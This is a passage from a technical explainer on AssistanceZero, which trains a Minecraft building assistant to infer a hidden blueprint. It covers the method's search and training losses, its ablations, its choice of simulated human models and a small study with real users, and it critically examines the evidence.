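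This saving means that the goal head can't represent how the material in one cell depends on the material in another. If a roof is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the goal head gives each roof cell a 50 per cent chance of either material, just as it would for a roof with a random mixture of the two. This doesn't affect the expected reward for placing a single block, which depends only on the probabilities for that cell because the edit distance adds up the work needed in each cell.

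When the person places a wooden roof block, the connection between cells matters because the rest of the roof is probably wood too. The network accounts for this by making a new prediction after every action. It was trained on many roofs, so it can raise the probability of wood across the whole roof at once.

### A search over both players' moves

Before each action, AssistanceZero runs a number of simulations. It stores the results in a tree, where each point is a possible history of the game and each branch is a pair of actions, one for each player. A simulation has these steps:

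1. Starting from the current history h, choose an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations or that deserves another try.
2. Draw a human action at random, using the probabilities from the human-action head.
3. Calculate the new grid and add the two actions to the history.
4. Estimate the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
5. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that is new to the tree. Run the network on this history to get a value estimate and fresh predictions.
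6. Add up the discounted rewards along the path, plus the value estimate at the end, and use the result to update the average value of every action on the path.

In step 1, the search picks the action a with the highest score:

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N / (1 + n_a)

Q is the action's average value so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and π is the probability the policy head assigns it. N is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, and n_a is the number that tried action a. The constant c, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often.

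Suppose there have been 16 simulations. Placing a wall block has an average value of 0.7, a policy probability of 0.5 and nine tries, so its score is 0.7 + 0.5 × 4/10, or 0.9. Breaking a block in the ground has an average value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.2, but the search has tried it once. Its score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 4/2, or 1.0, so the next simulation will try it again. When the simulations end, the assistant is more likely to choose an action the more times the search tried it.

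During training, the search runs 100 simulations before each action. There are over 20,000 possible actions, so if the search considered every placement separately, it could try only a small fraction of them. It therefore first chooses a type of action, such as placing or breaking, and then chooses the cell and the kind of block.

The search can in principle account for the benefit of waiting and learning, because each simulated human action leads to a new prediction of the blueprint. But 100 simulations can't look very far ahead when the human has many possible moves, so the search relies heavily on the value head's estimate of later rewards.

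### One block and one correction

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to place a stone block on top of a wall, and the goal head assigns probability p to stone in that cell. The block earns +1 if it belongs there and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is +0.2 when p is 0.6 and −0.2 when p is 0.4. The assistant gains on average when p exceeds one half, compared with two thirds in the earlier roof example.

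Placing a block of the wrong kind should also lose a point, since somebody has to break it before placing the right one. But in an appendix, Laidlaw and colleagues mention a reward of 0 for placing the wrong kind of block in a cell that needs a block. Under that rule, guessing would be even safer.

Now suppose that p is 0.6 and that the person's next action will either raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4, with equal probability. If the assistant waits, it will place the block only if p rises, for an expected reward of 0.6. With the discount, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.285. Placing the block now is worth 0.2. If p then falls to 0.4, the assistant can break the block again, for an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. This option adds 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.095, for a total of 0.295.

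Acting now is slightly better, because breaking a wrong block earns back the point that placing it lost. Mistakes in MBAG do little harm as long as someone fixes them quickly. They take up building time, but the reward doesn't include the person's irritation at having to clear up after the assistant. In a task where mistakes are harder to reverse, such as sending an email, the assistant would have more reason to wait.

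The search scores the assistant's block with the goal head's prediction from before the person's simulated action, which in this example always gives +0.2. If it used the prediction from after her action, the score would be +0.6 in some simulations and −0.2 in others. The average would be the same, but with only 100 simulations, the extra variation would make the estimates less reliable.

When the person places a block, the search has to estimate the reward using the prediction made after she places it, because she knows the blueprint and her choice is evidence about it. Suppose the goal head gave stone a probability of 0.3 in some cell, and she then places stone there. The earlier prediction would give an estimated reward of −0.4, as though she had probably made a mistake. If seeing her place it raises the probability to 0.9, the estimated reward is +0.8.

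A correction can change the prediction for many cells at once. Suppose the assistant thinks a wall is four blocks high with probability 0.6 and three blocks high with probability 0.4. It places a fourth row of six blocks, and the person breaks one of them. Assume that she would do this with probability 0.3 if the wall should be three blocks high, but only with probability 0.02, by accident, if it should be four. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fourth row belongs is now:

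(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.09

Before the correction, breaking any of the other five blocks had an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. Afterward it is 0.91 − 0.09, or +0.82, so the assistant should remove all five, and the person has to break only one block to show what she wants.

She might have broken the block for another reason. Suppose the 0.6 for a four-block wall includes a probability of 0.1 that the blueprint has a gap in that place, and that she would break the block with probability 0.3 in that case too. The probability that the rest of the row belongs then falls only to 0.25, and breaking a neighbouring block has an expected reward of +0.5 instead of +0.82. If the assistant waits and she breaks a second block, it can be more confident that she wants to remove the whole row.

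AssistanceZero's network learns from training games how the blueprint tends to differ from the grid after a person breaks a block, instead of doing this calculation with explicit hypotheses about the wall. If the simulated human often broke blocks by accident, the network would learn to give each correction less weight.

### Five training targets

The network and the search improve together. AssistanceZero plays 256 games in parallel for 64 steps each, pauses them, and stores what happened. It then trains the network on a sample of recent steps and continues the games with the updated network. For each step, training reduces the sum of five terms:

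L = λ₁ · KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ · (V − G)² − λ₃ · log p(θ | h) + λ₄ · KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ · log p(a^H | h)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. G is the discounted reward that actually followed, and p_old is the goal head's prediction from when the game was played. λ₁ to λ₅ are the terms' weights.

| Term | What it does | Weight |
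|---|---|---|
| KL(π_search ‖ π) | Moves the policy head towards the actions that the search preferred | 1 |
| (V − G)² | Moves the value head towards the reward that followed | 0.01 |
| −log p(θ \| h) | Raises the probability of the true blueprint | 3 |
| KL(p(θ \| h) ‖ p_old(θ)) | Keeps the goal head close to its earlier prediction | rises from 0 to 30 |
| −log p(a^H \| h) | Raises the probability of what the human actually did | 1 |

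The training program has the blueprint because it set up the game, so it can check the goal head's prediction for every cell at every step. This gives the network a much clearer signal about the house than PPO gets from the reward. A wrong prediction for a roof cell produces an error for that cell, whereas a low reward could be due to any action by either player. The assistant still has to act without seeing the blueprint, and it needs the correct answers only during training.

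The fourth term addresses overfitting caused by playing long games in short pieces. A full 1,500-step game takes about 23 rounds of training, so the network keeps seeing the same few hundred houses. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal head tended to overfit to these recent houses. For example, it could learn to predict a particular cottage under construction instead of learning how people build cottages in general.

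The network made its earlier prediction before it had trained on that step, so that prediction is less likely to rely on a memorised answer. The penalty discourages training from moving the new prediction too far from the earlier one. The penalty starts at zero, when the goal head has learned almost nothing, and grows as the predictions improve.

### Removing parts of the system

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained AssistanceZero without its memory, and separately without the penalty for overfitting. The margins of error for these versions are wider than in the main comparison.

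| Version | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.5% ± 3.2 | 154 ± 9 | 25.2% ± 4.6 |
| Without memory | 69.0% ± 3.6 | 192 ± 11 | −0.6% ± 5.2 |
| Without the penalty | 76.8% ± 2.6 | 167 ± 10 | 18.1% ± 5.1 |

The assistant was useless without memory. Laidlaw and colleagues expected memory to help, because the best action in a POMDP can depend on the whole history. The size of the effect is still surprising, because the network's input includes who last changed each cell, which provides much of the evidence about the house. The input doesn't include the order in which the person built things or where she has just been. With PPO, by contrast, removing memory helped slightly, perhaps because a simpler network was easier to train on such a noisy reward.

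The evidence that the overfitting penalty helps is weaker. Without the penalty, the assistant built about 7 percentage points less of the house, but the margins of error overlap.

Removing the search after training made almost no difference. The assistant built 27.3 per cent of the house when it took its actions straight from the policy head, and 27.0 per cent when it ran 20 simulations before each action. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that AssistanceZero doesn't beat PPO just by doing more computation during the game. By the end of training, the policy head seems to have learned what the search could add, though this comparison tested only 20 simulations per action.

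This also makes the assistant easier to run. An older gaming graphics card can run at most about twenty simulations in real time. The instructions for the released code, in PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, suggest using the policy head alone on a computer without a graphics card.

### How much training each method received

The comparison with PPO isn't equal in every respect, because AssistanceZero trained on 67 per cent more steps of play. Each round of training collected 16,384 steps, 64 from each of 256 games. PPO trained for 300 rounds (about 4.9 million steps) and AssistanceZero for 500 (about 8.2 million).

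AssistanceZero also reused its data more than PPO did. It stored the last 16 rounds of data and trained on 65,536 steps from them each round, or about 33 million steps in total. PPO trained on each new batch three times, or about 15 million steps in total. During training, AssistanceZero ran 100 simulations before each action, more than 800 million in total, while PPO ran none.

The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues released may have trained for longer than the 500 rounds listed in the published settings. Its file is numbered 2,000, according to the instructions on PyPI, but that number may count something other than rounds.

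More training alone probably wouldn't have let PPO match AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues describe PPO's assistants as settling on building little or nothing, and such an assistant learns little from playing more games the same way. But they didn't report a PPO run with as many steps as AssistanceZero or with a similar amount of computation. They also didn't test an assistant that plans with a predicted blueprint but learns its policy in some other way. The results show that the whole system works much better than PPO, but not how much of the improvement comes from the tree search, learning from the true blueprint or the longer training.

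## Choosing a model of the human

AssistanceZero learned good ways to help one simulated builder. Whether it can help anyone else depends on how much they resemble that builder, because it trained with no one else. Researchers had already spent several years comparing ways to build simulated partners, mostly in a much simpler game.

### Agents that practise with copies of themselves

A program can learn chess by playing against copies of itself (self-play). If a human opponent later makes a mistake that the copies never made, the program usually gains. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point out that in a cooperative game, such a mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, an agent can choose a path that gives a reward of 8 if its partner then makes the best move and 1 if she doesn't. An agent that has only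 practised with copies of itself expects her to make the best move, so it expects a reward of 8.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, the kitchen game from the empowerment experiments. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in most of their five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained a behaviour-cloned model on each half. They used one clone as the training partner for a PPO agent and the other to simulate a real person in the tests.

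Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but did much worse with the stand-in. They even struggled to match the first clone, which only imitated people. The PPO agent that had trained with the clone did much better, although the clone was fairly crude. It sometimes got stuck walking into the other player, so the researchers made it act at random after three steps in the same place.

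Sixty people then played, each with a single type of agent. The agent trained with the clone earned more than the self-play agents (p = 0.01), with a lead in three kitchens and about the same score in the other two. That result is somewhat fragile, because Carroll and colleagues had left out 41 games, many of them with people who mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

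The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and waited for soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would walk in only one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was smaller with real players because people learned to work around these habits, which the stand-in couldn't do.

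Planning with a human model can fail if the model is slightly wrong. A planner worked well with the stand-in when it knew exactly what the stand-in would do. When it used the other clone's policy instead, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, even though both clones came from the same set of recordings. The planner assumed that its partner always acted the same way in the same situation, which made such loops more likely.

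### Many partners and no human data

A clone also behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one might help simply by exposing an agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was an unlikely explanation for their results. But Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that variety can go a long way by itself. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

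1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights.
2. Save a copy of each agent before training, when it earns about half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
3. Train a new agent with all 96, without letting the partners learn any further.

The separate training runs produce different conventions, such as which way to walk around a counter, and the saved copies differ in skill. The partners do not change in response to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

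When the agent had trained with the weaker copies as well as the finished partners, it delivered an average of 10.6 soups together with a model that imitated human play, compared with 4.7 when it had trained only with finished partners. With a partner that acted more or less at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Using more than 32 training runs made little difference.

In a study with 114 people, teams delivered more soups with this agent than with agents trained by self-play or with a clone (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to the clone-trained agent, though only narrowly (p = 0.047). But the clone was trained on much less data than in the 2019 study. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half the data for the training partner. Training with varied partners can therefore beat training with a clone made from a few games, but an agent trained with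 a better clone might have done as well.

The method also needs a known and fixed reward. In these kitchens, everyone wants to deliver as many soups as possible, so the agent never has to infer a goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure in which a player who dislikes onions puts only tomatoes in the pot, and the agent adds onions anyway, ruining her soup. The proposed remedy is to include training partners with different preferences, even if those preferences earn less reward in the game.

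Other work addresses the variety of conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with four agents. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *CooT* (2025) uses transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to coordinate with a partner in context. In its human study, each participant played with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

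### Predicting habits

An assistant that infers goals from actions needs an explicit model of what people do, although an agent trained with many partners can cooperate without one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that the usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which treats every mistake as independent of the last.

Suppose someone can walk to work by route A or by the shorter route B, and Boltzmann rationality gives B a probability of 0.8. If she takes A four mornings in a row, the model still gives B a probability of 0.8 on the fifth. It already knows that she wants to get to work, so her earlier choices make no difference to its prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan's model assumes instead that people choose a whole policy π and then keep following it:

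P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Good policies are more likely, but each person can have a consistent habit that isn't optimal. Suppose 80 per cent of people usually take route B, 20 per cent usually take route A, and everyone takes their less usual route one morning in 20. After a person takes route A one morning, the probability that they take it again the next is 0.79. After four mornings on A, it is 0.95.

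There are too many policies to list, so a neural network takes the situation and a string of random numbers as input, and each string produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. A second network learns to predict a player's next action from her earlier ones, using thousands of games played by these policies.

Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions in recorded games of Overcooked no better than chance. Laidlaw and Dragan's new model predicted them nearly as well as a behavior-cloned model did, without any human training data, by adapting to each player during a game of less than three minutes. Agents trained with the new model as a partner also did better than agents trained with Boltzmann rationality, although they were tested only with a behavior-cloned model in place of a person.

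They expect a better model of habits to improve inferences about what people want. An assistant in MBAG would still have to tell habits from goals. Someone who always begins with the left wall may be planning something special there, or may just be used to starting on the left.

*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) kept behaviour cloning but started from a pretrained network. A new network acts almost at random, so it uses much of the scarce human data to learn how to play at all. The paper first trained a network by self-play in many kitchens, then fine-tuned it on recordings of people, so the network mainly had to learn from the recordings how people differ from near-optimal players.

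In Yang, Carroll and Dragan's tests, agents trained with ordinary clones did even worse than self-play agents, while agents trained with the improved clones did best. The ordinary clones in 2019 had an easier task, because each had to learn only one kitchen and received a hand-designed description of it. The tests also used simulated people, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real ones.

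### How piKL combines imitation and planning

For MBAG, Laidlaw and colleagues ended up with piKL, a method that Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts with a clone and improves its choices with a tree search. The simulated human can see the blueprint, so the search can calculate the reward exactly. At each point, it tries the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · π_BC(a | s) · √N / (1 + n_a)

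This is almost the same rule that AssistanceZero uses, with the clone's probability π_BC in place of the policy head. The search mostly follows the reward when c is small and stays closer to what the clone would do as c grows.

With enough simulations, the result is approximately the policy π that maximises:

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π_BC ‖ π), summed over the actions a

The second term is a penalty for departing from the clone, and its weight λ is proportional to c. Suppose the clone places the next correct block with probability 0.2 and pauses with probability 0.8, and that placing the block is worth 1 and pausing is worth 0. piKL then places the block with probability 0.24 when λ = 5, 0.45 when λ = 1, and 0.78 when λ = 0.3.

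Because the search assumes that the assistant will do nothing, the simulated human never plans a move to teach the assistant, unlike the pedagogic humans in the cooking games. Any teaching has to come from habits that the clone learned from real players.

### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build by maximising reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model also got a bonus for varying its actions, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational.

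The other six used recordings of 18 building sessions with five people. The person built alone in half of the sessions, and an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint in the rest. The researchers trained one clone on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on all 18, then made a piKL version of each.

They measured how well each model predicted people's actions by its cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower is better. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone. The last three columns of the table give the average share of the house completed after 5, 10 and 20 minutes.

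| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
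| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the best clone typically gave the person's real action a probability of about 15 per cent. The figure is about 14 per cent for the best piKL model and about one in 200,000 for PPO. The PPO model did worse than choosing at random from all 23,107 actions, which would score 10.05, because it often gave high probability to actions that people didn't take.

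The clones, by contrast, predicted people well but built far too slowly. Behaviour cloning trains a network on one action at a time, using only situations that people reached. When the clone builds alone, it has to continue from its own mistakes. One misplaced block creates a situation slightly unlike those in the recordings, which makes the next mistake more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues think these compounding errors explain the slow building.

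Even moderate error rates substantially slow a builder's progress. A builder who places 98 per cent of her blocks correctly gains a net 0.96 blocks per placement, because each mistake cancels out a correct block. At 80 per cent, the net gain falls to 0.6. piKL can recover from such mistakes more easily, since its search finds that breaking a misplaced block earns a point.

Predicting people better doesn't always make a clone build faster. When Laidlaw and colleagues stopped telling the best clone what its previous action had been, its predictions got worse, with cross-entropy rising from 1.89 to 2.40, but the share of the house it completed in five minutes rose from 17 to 22 per cent. One possible reason is that people often repeat an action, such as waiting or walking. Copying the last action is a good way to predict them, but it can keep a clone waiting for too long.

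The researchers also tried different values of piKL's constant c. At 10, the model completed 60 per cent of the house in five minutes, much more than real people did, and its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. At 50, the cross-entropy was 1.91, but the model completed only 36 per cent. They chose 30 partly because it matched people's speed. The close match in the table therefore comes partly from tuning and is not independent evidence that piKL builds the way people do.

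Finally, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight, for 100 games per pair. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, both in how much of the house the pair completed and in how much work the assistant saved the simulated human. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. In their later experiments, they used the assistant trained with the all-sessions piKL model.

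This test favours the piKL models somewhat. Each contains one of the three clones, so six of the eight models come from the same 18 sessions. An assistant that works with all six may have learned the habits of the five people in those sessions.

### What five people can support

Eighteen sessions are enough to rule out the purely reward-based models, because the differences in cross-entropy are so large. The sessions are much weaker evidence for small differences, such as 2.11 compared with 2.13 for the first two clones. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the clones and piKL models on sessions left out of training, but they don't specify whether the people who played those sessions also played any of the training sessions. If so, the scores partly measure how well a model predicts builders whose play it was trained on.

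More recordings would probably help. Training on all 18 sessions instead of the nine solo ones lowered the clone's cross-entropy from 2.11 to 1.89. Cross-entropy rose to 2.56 without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation, and to 2.41 without randomly swapping block types to create extra examples. Because the clone depends so much on these protections against memorisation, it is probably short of data.

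The best clone also did worse without its memory (2.13), which fits Laidlaw and Dragan's argument that someone's earlier actions reveal her habits. But five people can show only a few habits, and only one of the five had never played Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test some earlier ideas for coping with limited data, such as the Boltzmann policy distribution, clones that start from self-play, and a large population of varied partners. All eight of their models assume that the person knows exactly which house she wants, whereas the bandit players were still finding out what they liked.

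The recordings also contain only one kind of help, from a skilled human. An assistant in training makes mistakes that this helper would rarely make, so a clone learns from few examples of how people respond to them. Yang, Carroll and Dragan warn that reinforcement learning can exploit a human model's errors by steering the game into such unfamiliar situations. Carroll and colleagues suggested a remedy in 2019: record people playing with the current version of the agent, retrain the human model on those games, and repeat.

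## How the assistant performed against imitation and with real people

AssistanceZero's assistant trained with a simulated builder, so helping that builder again is a fairly easy test. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether it helped more than assistants trained the way commercial ones are, and whether it helped real people. They trained two other assistants by imitation and compared all three in simulation. Then 16 people built houses with AssistanceZero's assistant, one of the imitation-trained assistants and a human expert.

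### Two assistants that imitate

The first rival stands for coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which predict what a programmer will type next. The model behind Copilot learned from public code, and Laidlaw and colleagues treat each file of code as a record of somebody solving a task. They had no similar archive of Minecraft houses, so they made one:

1. The clone trained on all 18 recorded sessions built houses in 10,000 games, with the blueprint in view.
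2. The researchers deleted the blueprint from the records of those games.
3. A recurrent network learned to predict the builder's next action from what was left.

This pretrained assistant takes the action it predicts the builder will take next, but it acts mainly when it is confident. Before choosing, it raises each action's probability to the power of 1/0.3 and rescales the results to sum to one. If the network gives a 30 per cent chance to placing a particular block and a 70 per cent chance to waiting, the assistant places the block only about 6 per cent of the time. If the chances were reversed, it would place the block 94 per cent of the time.

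A likely weakness of this design is that the clone knew the blueprint, so each block it placed was evidence about the house. An assistant that copies the clone may treat blocks it placed on a wrong guess as evidence too, and keep building on them.

The second baseline starts from the pretrained network and is trained to copy the experienced player who had acted as the helper in nine of the recorded sessions. It represents supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of RLHF. The helper knew no more about the house than the assistant would, so in principle the assistant could copy everything the helper did.

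To tune this rival method, Laidlaw and colleagues trained 540 versions with different settings, tested each in 100 games with the clone, and tested the best 20 again in 1,000 games. They chose the version that itself built the largest share of the house. It had kept most of the pretrained network but relearned the final layers, which choose the actions.

### Results with the simulated builder

All three assistants then helped the piKL builder with houses from the test set.

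| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% ± 3.3 |

The assistants trained by imitation saved the builder four or five actions out of 245, which could be due to chance. AssistanceZero's assistant saved 66, or 27 per cent, about what one would expect from an assistant that builds a quarter of the house. The builder needed about 2.7 actions for each percentage point of the house when working alone, and almost the same number for each point it built with the assistant there. Correcting the assistant's mistakes therefore can't have used up much of the saving.

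The evidence that AssistanceZero helped complete more of the house is weaker. Its range of 90.2 to 95.0 per cent overlaps with the fine-tuned assistant's range of 89.7 to 91.1. The two averages differ by 2.2 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 2.5. Laidlaw and colleagues write that their assistant was better on every measure, but the difference on this measure is too small to be sure.

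AssistanceZero's margins for completion and human actions are also about three times as wide as the imitators'. Laidlaw and colleagues say that each assistant played 1,000 games. After that many games in the comparison with PPO, AssistanceZero's margin for completion was only 0.9 points. Its margin of 2.4 points here would be more typical of about 100 games. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it hardly affects the result for actions saved, because that result is far larger than its margin.

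AssistanceZero's assistant also had an advantage because it had trained with this same piKL builder. The pretraining games, by contrast, came from the clone, which builds much more slowly, and the researchers had also tuned the fine-tuned assistant with the clone. The next experiment was a fairer test because none of the assistants had trained with the people in it.

### Sixteen people and sixteen houses

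Each participant received a different house from the test set and built it five times. The first round was practice without an assistant. In the other four, the participant built once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero's assistant, and once with an experienced Minecraft player who wasn't one of the paper's authors. As usual in MBAG, only the participant could see the blueprint. According to the project's website, even the human expert had never seen the house before.

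People get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so someone who built alone first and with an assistant last might need fewer actions with the assistant just from practice. The researchers varied the order using a Latin square, in which each condition comes first, second, third and last equally often, so the effect of practice should roughly cancel out across the group. They told participants nothing about the assistants, not even whether the three were different.

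After each round with an assistant, participants rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5. The averages were:

- 4.0 for the human expert (± 0.5);
- 3.1 for AssistanceZero's assistant (± 0.4);
- 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant (± 0.3).

The margins are 90 per cent confidence intervals. The 1.4-point gap between the two programs is nearly five times its standard error, even if one treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups of people. This is strong evidence that the participants found AssistanceZero's assistant more helpful, even though there were only 16 of them.

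It closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues call it nearly as helpful as the expert in one caption but acknowledge a sizeable gap in the main text. The main text fits the ratings better, since 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale.

The researchers also counted how many blocks each participant placed or broke, and divided that by the number from the same person's solo round. A person who needed 300 actions alone and 240 with help would score 0.8. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone (p < 0.05). The size of the reduction appears in a chart but not in the paper's text.

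This was a one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction. With 16 people, the average saving has to be about 1.75 times its standard error to pass, compared with 2.13 for the more common two-sided test. Laidlaw and colleagues report only that p was below 0.05, so it isn't clear whether the result would also have passed a two-sided test. They had good reason to expect a reduction from the simulated results, so the choice is defensible, but the evidence for fewer actions is weaker than the evidence from the ratings. The count also leaves out walking, waiting and total time, so an assistant could lower it while slowing the person down.

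### What the assistant had learned to do

Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would break others that were wrong for the same reason. Participants said the fine-tuned assistant was no help at all.

The assistant could learn to respond to corrections without being programmed to, because the piKL builder it practiced with corrects mistakes. Over millions of steps, the assistant made many mistakes and saw how the builder corrected them. The fine-tuned assistant had only the expert's nine sessions to learn from. A skilled helper probably makes few mistakes, so those sessions would contain few examples of how to respond when the builder breaks one of the helper's blocks.

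Imitation has another limit, illustrated by the assistant that finishes the roof while the person works elsewhere. An assistant that predicts the person's next action would tend to follow her to the other part of the house. Even when its prediction is right, it places a block she was about to place herself, which saves her one action at most and may get in her way. An assistant trained to maximize the shared reward can learn to do something useful that she isn't about to do.

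The project's website shows clips of the foundation, the roof and the correction, along with full recordings of two participants in all four conditions. The clips show that the assistant can do these things with real people, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose them as examples and didn't count how often each behaviour occurred or how often the assistant misread a correction.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

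The fine-tuned assistant represents only the first stage of RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't go on to train an assistant with a reward model fitted to people's judgements.

*AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games* points out that RLHF is usually designed for a single agent, whereas MBAG has a second player. But holding the human model fixed turns the game into a single-agent problem, and both PPO and AssistanceZero were trained this way. An RLHF assistant could have been trained with the same simulated builder.

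Deciding what the raters should compare is harder. With chatbots, they usually compare two versions of the last message in a conversation. The closest equivalent in MBAG would be two versions of one action, but more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater can't easily say whether moving left was more helpful than moving up. Comparing longer clips would avoid this problem. In the 2022 BASALT competition, one team trained a reward model on people's preferences between videos of its agent. In simulation, a program could replace the raters by checking in which clip the assistant made more progress toward the blueprint.

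Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning alone can often bring a language model close to the performance of RLHF. This argument is less convincing for MBAG, because a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before fine-tuning, whereas the Minecraft network had learned from games played by a clone of five people, and then from nine sessions of expert help.

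An RLHF assistant trained with PPO would probably have done badly too. Even with rewards calculated from the true blueprint, the best PPO assistant built only 7.2 per cent of the house, and a reward model fitted to people's ratings would be less accurate. But that failure would mainly be evidence about PPO, not human feedback. A more informative experiment would give both assistants the same network and tree search and vary only the source of the reward.

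The result might depend on how much the raters see. If they could see the blueprint and watch whole games, the reward model might come close to the true reward, and the two assistants might behave similarly. If they saw only ten-second clips, they might prefer an assistant that places a likely block to one that waits for more evidence, even when waiting would work better. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise RLHF for encouraging this kind of overconfidence, but their experiments don't test the criticism. MBAG might not be the best place to test it, because a wrong block is easy to remove and an assistant often loses little by guessing.

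In their abstract, Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that AssistanceZero outperformed imitation learning and model-free reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes PPO. Their lay summary for the conference where they presented the paper is less precise. They write there that they compared their assistant with one built using "similar techniques to ChatGPT" and that ChatGPT's developers use RLHF, so a reader could easily conclude that the new assistant had beaten RLHF.

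### The same recordings used in two ways

The imitation-based assistants and AssistanceZero all depended on the same 18 recordings. The fine-tuned assistant learned to copy the helper in the recordings, while AssistanceZero's assistant trained with a model of the builder.

Using the recordings to model the builder makes sense when they are this scarce, because the assistant can then train with that model as much as it needs to. The experiments support this approach well, but they provide less evidence about tasks where good examples of help are plentiful. Laidlaw and colleagues tried many settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but they didn't test how much it would improve with 90 or 900 sessions from an expert.

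Unlike the imitators, AssistanceZero was also trained with rewards calculated from the true blueprint. The comparison therefore can't show how much of its advantage came from handling uncertainty about the goal and how much came from learning by trial and error with an accurate reward. The household experiments with NOPA included a helper that acted on the single most likely goal. Testing a similar assistant in MBAG, trained the same way as AssistanceZero but with only one guess about the house at a time, would help separate the two explanations.

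### A silent assistant and a fixed plan

Participants could show the assistant what they wanted only by building. Someone who could speak to it might say that the walls should be three blocks high, so the assistant wouldn't have to find out by building them too tall. CLIPS did much better when it could use instructions as well as actions. AssistanceZero's results show how much an assistant can learn from actions alone, but not how much those actions would add if the person could also explain what she wanted.

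The lack of conversation may also have limited human helpers. In the recorded sessions used for training, the expert and the builder could see each other's actions but had no other way to communicate. If the same restriction applied in the study, the expert's rating of 4.0 is a poor guide to how helpful a person free to ask questions could be.

The researchers also assigned each participant a house and displayed its plan, and each participant had already built that house once before the four test rounds. This probably made their actions unusually clear evidence of the goal. A person designing her own house might experiment, like the learners in the assistive bandit, by building half a wall to see how it looks and then taking it down. An assistant trained with builders who always know what they want could mistake that experiment for a decision and finish the wall.

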